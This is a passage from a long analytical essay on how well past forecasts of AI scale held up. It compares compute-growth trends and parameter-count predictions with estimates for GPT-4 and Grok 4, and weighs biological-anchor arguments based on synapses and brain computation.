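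| Who pays | Most they could spend on one experiment | When the trend reaches that limit |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google | After 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion, 1% of GDP | After 5 to 6 years |

The formula in Carey's footnotes slightly understates how fast costs would rise, and correcting it moves each limit three to six months earlier. Chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would delay each limit by only three or four years. Carey quotes Brockman telling the hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to last five more years, and calls this "a bold prediction".

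Carey presented his figures as upper limits, and growth stopped long before it reached them. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute of the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used about one and a half times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or about twice as much by OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used about 550 times as much.

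In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a new projection of the cost of continuing OpenAI's training-compute trend. They concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made the trend unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun. The slowdown had started about four years earlier.

OpenAI's own account of the period suggests that training compute grew so fast because researchers began using many more chips. Until 2014 most researchers trained a network on one to eight chips. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100, and after that new methods let them use far more. A laboratory that moves from one chip to a thousand can raise its compute a thousandfold without better hardware, but the next thousandfold increase requires a million chips. OpenAI had fitted its trend line to a period when these increases were still cheap.

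### Slower trends from larger samples

Some of the researchers who measured the growth in model size also studied compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 notable systems, where OpenAI had used 15. They found three rates of growth:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21.3 months |
| 2010 to 2022 | Ordinary | 5.7 months |
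| Late 2015 to 2022 | Unusually large | 9.9 months |

The unusually large systems began with AlphaGo, an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, and used about a hundred times as much compute as ordinary systems of the same date. There were only 16 of them. Sevilla and colleagues picked them out by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that gave the same selection. They warned that the slower growth among these systems might be noise. The 95% range for the doubling time is 7.7 to 17.1 months.

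Their data help explain OpenAI's result. Training compute doubled every 3.0 months across the seven large systems from late 2015 to December 2017, and every 8.7 months across the 15 that followed, up to February 2022. OpenAI's chart ended midway through the jump to a new class of system, much as Nvidia's slide ended on GPT-3.

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of fourfold growth a year amounts to a doubling every six months. This is close to the 2022 rate for ordinary systems, although the 2024 estimate describes the largest ones. A related 2024 analysis put the growth at four to five times a year.

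The table below extends each trend to the release dates of GPT-4 (March 2023) and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). Epoch AI estimates that training these models took about 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, respectively.

| Trend | Starting point | March 2023 (FLOP) | July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, 1.6 × 10^23 in October 2017 | 9 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 9.9 months | Fitted line for large systems, 8 × 10^23 in February 2022 | 2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
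| Sevilla and colleagues, 5.7 months | The same | 4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, 6 months | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 in March 2023 | (starting point) | 5 × 10^26 |
| Estimated compute | | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |

The 2022 rate for large systems was fitted to the kind of model in question, but it gave forecasts that were too low by a factor of 10 for GPT-4 and 36 for Grok 4. The faster rate, taken from ordinary systems, gave forecasts that were too low by a factor of about five for GPT-4 and about four for Grok 4.

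Epoch AI's rate gives the right answer for Grok 4, but the exact match is partly luck. The same rate gives a result three times too low when starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 4 × 10^25 FLOP in July 2024, and two and a half times too high when starting from the summer of 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Epoch AI published its estimate in August 2024, so only the last year of this comparison tests a forecast. An error of two or three times is still small compared with the errors in the forecasts of 100 trillion parameters.

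For 2026, OpenAI's spending offers an indirect check. In court testimony that May, Brockman put the company's computing costs at about $30 million in 2017 and a projected $50 billion in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). That is growth of 2.3 times a year. If the price of compute kept falling at the rates Carey used, the compute OpenAI could buy grew 2.8 to 4.1 times a year. This agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's rate, though much of the money pays for answering users' requests rather than training.

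### From compute to the size of a model

To predict a parameter count from a compute trend, a forecaster also has to assume how developers will divide compute between parameters and training tokens.

In August 2021, four months after Huang's speech, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story that considered training costs and chip supply as well as model size. In the story, the largest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and take up a significant part of Nvidia's chip output. Developers then find it hard to scale up further, and the largest training run by 2024 uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

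Kokotajlo's parameter and compute figures were both close. PaLM, the largest dense model, had 540 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B used 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If his two figures describe the same models, they also imply about 17 trillion training tokens, or 33 per parameter. The largest dense models of 2021 had used fewer than two tokens per parameter, and DeepMind had not yet published its argument for training on more text. He was wrong about the stall, since Grok 4 used about ten times as much compute as his figure for 2024.

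In early 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, one forecaster worked out the model's likely size step by step:

1. OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months, with each chip sustaining 160 teraFLOP per second. The middle estimate was 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. By DeepMind's scaling law, the best model for that much compute would have between 175 billion and 280 billion parameters, with 200 billion as the best guess.
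3. A model with 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens would have a certain prediction error. A straight line fitted to earlier models' errors and scores then gave 78.9% on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

The compute estimate was 3.6 times too low, though the true figure was within the range the assumptions allowed. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, higher than the forecaster had predicted. The line in the last step was also rough, giving GPT-3 and Gopher almost the same predicted error even though GPT-3 had scored 43.9% on the test and Gopher 60.0%.

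A better compute estimate would not have revealed GPT-4's full size. With 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. For Epoch AI's 2 × 10^25 FLOP:

N = √(2 × 10^25 ÷ 120) ≈ 410 billion

Another estimate, from the spring of 2023, used Epoch AI's compute figure in this way to get 400 billion parameters, with a range of 100 billion to a trillion. Its author thought the reports of a trillion parameters were probably too high. The more detailed leaks later put the total at 1.8 trillion, above that range. The calculation assumes a dense model, and the total size of a sparse model is hard to infer from its training compute.

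The method works better for dense models. For Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, it gives a best size of about 580 billion parameters, 1.4 times the actual number. Meta trained a smaller model on more text, which reduces the compute needed to serve its many users.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2021: largest model in 2023 | 100 trillion parameters | 1.8 trillion in total (GPT-4, leaked) | 56 times too high |
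| Kokotajlo, 2021: largest models in 2023 | 500 billion parameters | 1.8 trillion in total | 3.6 times too low |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: largest run by 2024 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 4 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | Small |
| Early 2023: GPT-4's compute | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | 3.6 times too low |
| Early 2023: GPT-4's size | 200 billion parameters | 1.8 trillion in total | 9 times too low |

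The forecast in the last row looks more accurate if it is read as a forecast of active parameters, since GPT-4 may have used about 220 billion of its expert parameters on each token. But the forecaster wrongly expected a dense model and underestimated the compute, and these two errors partly cancelled out.

### Brockman's "five orders of magnitude" as compute

In 2019, Brockman said a brain-sized network was "five orders of magnitude" away. If he was counting from GPT-2, that would be 150 trillion parameters. But his remark fits OpenAI's 2018 compute trend equally well. At roughly tenfold growth a year, compute would rise by five orders of magnitude in five years, the period in which he expected OpenAI to spend Microsoft's money. VentureBeat reported at the time that OpenAI's need for enormous computing power was part of the reason for the Microsoft deal, and cited the same trend.

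Epoch AI compares the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the 10,000-fold growth from GPT-4 to the runs it expects by 2030. That puts GPT-2's training compute at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so Brockman's target becomes:

2 × 10^21 × 100,000 = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

In July 2024, exactly five years after his remark, Llama 3.1 405B was trained with a fifth of the target compute. A year later, Grok 4 was trained with 2.5 times the target. If the training compute of the largest runs had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's release, it would have reached the target in about November 2024.

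Read as a prediction about training compute, the forecast was only a few months to a year late, while the parameter version was wrong by a factor of at least 56. But choosing the reading that came true is unfair to forecasters who stated their units. Brockman also spoke of a network "close to the size of the human brain", which sounds more like a parameter count than an amount of compute. OpenAI has not published the training compute of its later models, so the evidence that the threshold was crossed comes only from other companies' models.

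### Why compute was the steadier quantity

In early 2022, a forecaster who looked only at recent years would have had no obvious reason to prefer training compute to parameter count, because both had grown at similar rates with similar scatter. Across all the systems that Sevilla and colleagues collected, training compute doubled every 4.5 months between December 2017 and February 2022 (R² = 0.36). Villalobos and colleagues found that model sizes doubled every 4.2 months over almost the same period (R² = 0.31).

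Among the largest systems, training compute still doubled every 8.7 months, with an R² of 0.68, while model size showed no trend. Part of the compute trend's fit comes from selection, because Sevilla and colleagues defined large systems by their compute.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, so it can keep growing when one of the two stops. PaLM, a dense model, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022. Llama 3.1 405B, also dense, is a quarter smaller but used 16 times as much compute two years later, because Meta trained it on far more text. That increase is equivalent to compute doubling about every seven months.

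The record for compute is also longer. Villalobos and colleagues measured fast growth in model size only from 2018, but compute had been doubling about every six months since 2010. A 12-year trend was less likely to be a brief burst, though OpenAI's six-year record shows that a few years of rapid growth can mislead.

Compute is also tied to things that a forecaster can count. A developer needs chips, electricity and money for every FLOP, and each of them takes time to supply. Epoch AI used this to test whether fourfold growth could continue until 2030, when the trend would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The power calculation runs:

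- Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 chips at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or about 27 megawatts.
- By 2030, better chips should cut the power needed by a factor of four, lower-precision numbers by two and longer runs by three, or 24 in all.
- 27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts

Six gigawatts is more than Epoch AI expected any single site to have by 2030, but a company could spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI then made similar calculations for the other limits:

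| Limit | What might be available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing signals through the network | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

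These ranges are wide, and the lowest estimate would limit training compute to a twentieth of what the trend predicts. Epoch AI also left open whether companies would be willing to invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. But other people can check each number against chip orders and plans for power stations, which they couldn't do with Nvidia's slide.

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs would reach that size in late 2029.

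### What do compute figures miss?

Most recent compute figures are estimates. OpenAI aimed to get within a factor of two or three of the true figure even for models with published designs, and outsiders know less about closed models. When compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold error shifts the estimated date of a compute milestone by about nine months. The exact date of crossing 2 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore uncertain, but an error of that size is far too small to bring OpenAI's 2018 trend into line with what happened.

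People also tend to remember forecasts that succeeded. Kokotajlo's story is famous largely because so much of it came true, and many less accurate stories from 2021 are probably forgotten. This bias is less of a problem for the trend lines, because anyone could extend the published rates. Two of the four in the table above missed Grok 4 by a factor of more than 30, so a forecast isn't necessarily reliable because it is based on compute.

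Deciding what to count as training compute has also become harder. GPT-3's compute went almost entirely into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used almost as much compute on this stage as on pretraining. Leaving it out would roughly halve the model's total, and the trend that seemed to fit exactly would then overestimate that total by about a factor of two.

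Models can also use more compute when they answer, by reasoning at length first, and training compute does not include this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same prediction error after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

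Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. Developers started using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. One of the four measures, based on unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Those tasks give a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the work that recent reinforcement learning has focused on.

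Even within pretraining, the same compute now achieves more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

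Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. The gains could be quite different at the scale of a leading model. Still, a forecaster who assumed that the same amount of training compute would produce equally capable models in 2019 and 2025 would have underestimated the later models.

### Prediction error fell faster in 2026

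New data from OpenAI raise the same problem for scaling laws. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss is the average prediction error, which the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe. Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare models and agree on safety standards.

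METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. METR fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.10 in eight months, which is more than it would fall in three years at the old rate.

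DeepMind's formula (with the corrected constants) would suggest a slowdown instead. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers divide it well between parameters and tokens, the avoidable part of the error shrinks by about 22% a year. For a model that starts with GPT-4's compute, the loss falls by 0.018 in the first year, 0.014 in the second and 0.011 in the third. DeepMind and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but steady growth in compute should produce the same pattern of shrinking gains.

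A rival explanation requires no change in the underlying laws. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of ordinary research at once, along with computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research, and that date is close to the bend in METR's chart.

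The earlier part of the record fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Other developers kept increasing the size of their training runs, so a forecast for the whole industry could be right while one for OpenAI's pretraining was wrong.

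Some also doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. The newer tokens are longer on average, so each is harder to predict. Without a correction, that would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the difference between the two rates, but it would not explain a sudden bend two years after the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data.

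In December Anthropic published a loss curve for its own models, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling law paper, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss remains useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki had already named that limitation, and had added that laboratories are difficult to compare and that nobody knows how low loss can go.

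If OpenAI was mainly catching up, loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its spare capacity and research backlog. If better training methods are arriving faster, loss could keep falling at the new pace, and forecasts based on compute alone would be too low. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them.

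## Was the brain's synapse count a sensible target?

Forecasters of brain-sized models rarely spelled out why such a model should be as capable as a person. The argument behind the target runs roughly like this:

1. A network's ability depends mainly on its size.
2. A synapse does about as much work as one parameter.
3. A network with 100 trillion parameters should therefore be about as able as a human brain.

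Brockman's 2019 hypothesis that a network close to the size of the brain could match people depends on both premises. Huang was predicting the size of models and mentioned the brain only as a loose comparison, so his forecast doesn't depend on either premise.

### Does ability depend on size?

The scaling laws show that larger networks do better when nothing else changes, but training data and methods also affect performance. Chinchilla outscored the much larger Gopher, and between 2022 and 2024, better text, longer training and newer methods cut the size a model needed to pass 60% on the MMLU test by a factor of 142.

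A forecaster can infer little about a model's ability from its parameter count without also knowing how the developer trained it. Brains learn from different material and in a different way, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how many parameters match one synapse couldn't predict most of what a brain-sized model could do.

### How much can a synapse store?

One way to convert synapses into parameters is to count the bits each can store. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment in the rat hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories. Many synapses sit on spines, small bumps on a neuron's receiving branches, and a larger spine generally means a stronger synapse. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same branch. Both have received the same signals, so if experience sets their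 strength, their spines should be the same size. Any difference in size shows how imprecisely that strength is set.

The team reconstructed a block of tissue 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres from electron microscope images and found ten such pairs, then added seven from two other animals. The volumes within a pair typically varied by only 8.3%, while the largest spine in the block was about 60 times the size of the smallest. An ideal observer could tell apart 26 sizes in that range 69% of the time, with each size about 17% larger than the one before. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

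Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses would hold 59 terabytes, as much as 29 trillion 16-bit parameters, which lowers the target. However, developers can also run a finished model at 4 bits per parameter, so much of the 16-bit precision is evidently unnecessary. At 4 bits, a parameter stores almost as much as a synapse.

Bartol and colleagues describe 4.7 bits per synapse as a minimum, but a later study suggests that experience may control less than that. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* maps a block of mouse visual cortex about 17,000 times as large as theirs. Synapse size in that block looked like the sum of a two-valued part (large or small) and a graded part. Paired synapses tended to agree in the two-valued part but not in the graded part, which may be mostly random fluctuation.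 If so, learning sets little more than one bit per synapse, at least between the cells in that study.

*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that the brain stores information in where synapses grow, as well as in their strength. If a new synapse could form at any of 1,000 places, its location can hold up to 10 bits, twice as much as its strength. A fully connected artificial layer can't store information this way, because every node already connects to every node in the next layer. Counting this information pushes the target back up, though 10 bits is a maximum, and a working brain may be able to retrieve much less.

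### How much does a neuron compute?

A node in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs and applies one simple rule to the sum. A cortical neuron does more, because inputs that arrive close together on a branch can strengthen or weaken one another before they reach the cell body. To find out how much more, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks in 2021 to reproduce the output of a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron. Their main network had seven layers and 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, although a four-layer network did almost as well.

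That study's four-layer version took 2,200 synapses as input and had 31 million parameters, or about 14,000 per synapse. It had more than three times as many parameters as Beniaguev's, mainly because it divided time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond. The parameter count therefore depends heavily on how researchers design the imitation.

Multiplying 9.2 million parameters by the neocortex's 20 billion neurons gives an absurdly large total, and it is probably the wrong calculation. Many of those parameters presumably describe how any neuron of that type responds, so a simulation could share them among billions of cells. A machine also doesn't need to reproduce a neuron's voltage millisecond by millisecond to write or reason well. Still, the finding is evidence against treating a neuron as a simple node, and so against treating a synapse as a single weight.

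The table converts each result into a brain-equivalent model, assuming 100 trillion synapses and 16-bit parameters for the first three rows:

| What the parameters have to match | Brain-equivalent size |
|---|---|
| One bit per synapse | 6 trillion |
| 4.7 bits of strength | 29 trillion |
| 4.7 bits of strength and 10 bits of location | 92 trillion |
| The behaviour of each neocortical neuron, with nothing shared | 184,000 trillion |

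The figure of 100 trillion is inside this range, but so is almost any other number a forecaster might have picked.

### Counting operations instead

Carlsmith avoided the exchange rate by asking how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what the brain does. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long review on his blog, explains the central calculation. A synapse has work to do only when a spike, the electrical pulse from a firing neuron, arrives. So the estimate multiplies synapses by spikes per second, and then by the arithmetic needed to represent each spike's effect:

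- Low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP per second
- High end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP per second

The allowance of up to 100 FLOP covers some of the complications inside a neuron. Carlsmith compared the result with three other kinds of evidence: artificial systems that do the work of a small part of the brain, such as the retina; the brain's energy use, which sets a physical limit on its computing; and how much its cells communicate. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough. He put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at under 10%.

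Ten V100 chips, which cost about $100,000 in 2020, could reach 10^15 FLOP per second. If Carlsmith was right, laboratories already had enough hardware to run a brain-equivalent program and lacked only the program. That same year, his colleague Ajeya Cotra took up the separate question of how much it would cost to produce one by training.

### From operations to parameters to training compute

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main route from the brain to a training budget had four steps:

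1. **Operations.** She centred her estimate on 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model processes what a person would in one second (three or four words of text, for a reader). That is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for cruder designs.
2. **Parameters.** Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she thought 0.1 to 10 runs per second would match human speed. Dividing 10^16 by these rates gives anything from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion parameters. She settled on a central figure of about 300 trillion.
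3. **Data.** A scaling law gives the number of training samples for a model of that size. The length of each sample depends on the "effective horizon", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped.
4. **Training compute.** She multiplied the operations per subjective second by the length of a sample and by the number of samples.

With a horizon of about 30 seconds and roughly one sample per parameter, the last step gives:

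10^16 × 30 × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^32 FLOP

Cotra notes that 300 trillion is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The two figures are close partly because she started from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's operations, which starts from a synapse count. Their agreement is therefore not fully independent support for the synapse target. Her range for the parameter count spans a factor of 10,000, whereas the vendors and commentators usually gave a single number.

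Nor did she rely on this route alone. Epoch AI's summary of the report lists six "anchors", each a different guess at the training compute needed with the methods of 2020:

| Anchor | Weight | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 15% | 10^32 |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 |
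| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, horizon of days to decades | 20% | 10^37 |
| All the computing done by nervous systems during evolution | 10% | 10^41 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. Under DeepMind's later rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training a dense 300-trillion-parameter model would take about 10^31 FLOP. That is a tenth of the short-horizon figure, but still 20,000 times Grok 4's training compute.

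Cotra combined the anchors with projections of what developers could afford. She gave a transformative model an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 50% chance by about 2050.

### How the projections turned out

Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to 2040, by August 2022. Alexander returned to her report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that its date no longer looked plausible, although most of its structure had held up. He drew on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who checked the assumptions in Cotra's report and Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to it against Epoch AI's measurements.

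Both were fairly close on spending and the price of computing. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February of that year, cost about $400 million to train. That error is small compared with the errors in the parameter forecasts.

She did much worse on algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She expected gains of about 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%. Alexander says the forecasts for hardware, spending and methods together implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years that difference compounds to a factor of about 230, of which methods account for a factor of 65 and physical compute for only 3.5.

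Cotra's main source was the OpenAI paper on image recognition that Fridman had used for his price forecasts. It measured progress towards a level of accuracy first reached in 2012, which was an easy target by 2020, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Cotra assumed an even slower rate than the paper's, because she thought a transformative model would be harder to optimize for than a fixed benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

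The anchors themselves are harder to grade because people disagree about which model will count as transformative, but they can be compared with recent training runs. If training methods became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the anchor based on one human childhood and youth, and about 1/800 of the short-horizon anchor.

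Another weakness emerged only in 2026. Cotra had judged how far human designs fall short of natural ones using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on David Schneider-Joseph's observation that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. They were therefore poor evidence of how good neural networks were in 2020, which her calculation needed. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this.

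### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method altogether in December 2021. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue that opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had also compared computers with the brain. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for around 2010, but that year passed without it.

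Besides criticizing the bad record of such forecasts, Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computing the brain does doesn't determine how much a machine needs, because that depends on how well its designers understand the problem. He also expected that if existing methods were going to take until 2050, researchers would find new ones long before then.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied within weeks that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had estimated when training a single enormous model would become affordable, but had not claimed that AI would arrive that way. Epoch AI similarly writes in its summary that the date can serve as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives, because this approach relies on brute force. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence, writing that ignorance of how to build AI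 could also push the cost above any figure taken from biology, in which case the estimate would not be an upper bound either.

Alexander returned to the argument in 2026 with more evidence. He concluded that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner, but that progress had come from scaling up existing methods, much as Cotra assumed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a rebuttal published the same month, counts reasoning models as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. It argues that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One reader replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace scaling for long.

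The rebuttal also criticizes the averaging of anchors. Multiplying five rough guesses works well if each is off by about a factor of two, since the errors partly cancel and the result is usually within a factor of five, but it fails if one guess has no connection with the answer. Nematode worms account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor, which the rebuttal cites as a sign that the method had gone wrong. Alexander replies that averaging the anchors hardly matters, because keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date.

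Perhaps the most candid defence of biological anchors is a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). A researcher whose group Open Philanthropy had funded called them the worst way to predict timelines "except all those other approaches". In a later reply, the researcher conceded that one crucial assumption, that the gap between natural and artificial designs is roughly constant, rested on an eight-page document.

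Moravec's date was too early and Cotra's now looks too late, as we would expect if the brain's computing power is a poor guide to timing. But two cases are weak evidence, and Cotra's largest known error had nothing to do with the brain. A synapse count alone is easier to reject, because it has the weaknesses of her anchors without her wide ranges and omits training compute.

### Hinton's inference from the mismatch

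Geoffrey Hinton drew a different lesson from the comparison, suggesting that large language models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain does. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, he told MIT Technology Review that the brain has 100 trillion connections and the models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person.

Hinton's observation is strong evidence against the idea that a network needs 100 trillion connections to store a great deal of knowledge. His conclusion about learning is less certain, because the models also trained on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read four words a second for eight hours a day would read about 3.4 billion words in 80 years. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute implies about 16 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 such lifetimes of reading.

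Brains have a great many connections but little experience to learn from, while AI developers have plenty of text but pay for every parameter. An 80-year life lasts 2.5 billion seconds, so the brain has about 40,000 synapses for each second of experience. Llama 3.1 405B had about 40 training tokens for each parameter. A second of sight and sound carries more information than a token, but even if it were worth a thousand tokens, the brain would still have 40 synapses per token. By the scaling laws of 2022, developers should build a much smaller network and train it for longer.

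So current training methods look better than the brain at packing facts into few connections, and worse at learning from a small amount of language. Hinton disputes the second part, pointing out that a trained language model can pick up a new task from very few examples. That comparison is fairer than one that starts from nothing, since people also bring earlier learning to a new task, but it leaves out the enormous amount of training the model needed first. Much of the brain handles sight, movement and running the body, so not all its synapses are available for the kind of knowledge Hinton was comparing.

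### What smaller models can do

Models with published sizes already outperform most people at some demanding work. DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, is built on a model with about 670 billion parameters, 1/150 of the commonly cited synapse count. DeepSeek reported that the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American mathematics undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It generated and checked many attempts at each problem, so extra computation while answering made up for some of what a larger model might have offered.

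The best evidence on longer tasks comes from closed models. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once. In February, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, though she still thought AI systems were behind human researchers in judgement and creativity.

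Anthropic has not published the size of Opus 4.6. But outside estimates put the leading models of 2026 at around 10 trillion parameters, and the top of the range for GPT-5.5, 28.7 trillion, is less than a third of 100 trillion. Unless those estimates are badly wrong, a network can do a day or more of skilled programming with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

The comparison by operations points the same way. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters on each token, at two FLOP per parameter. Writing at 33 tokens per second, which Patel and Wong give as a fast human reading speed, it needs:

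2 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 33 ≈ 7 × 10^12 FLOP per second

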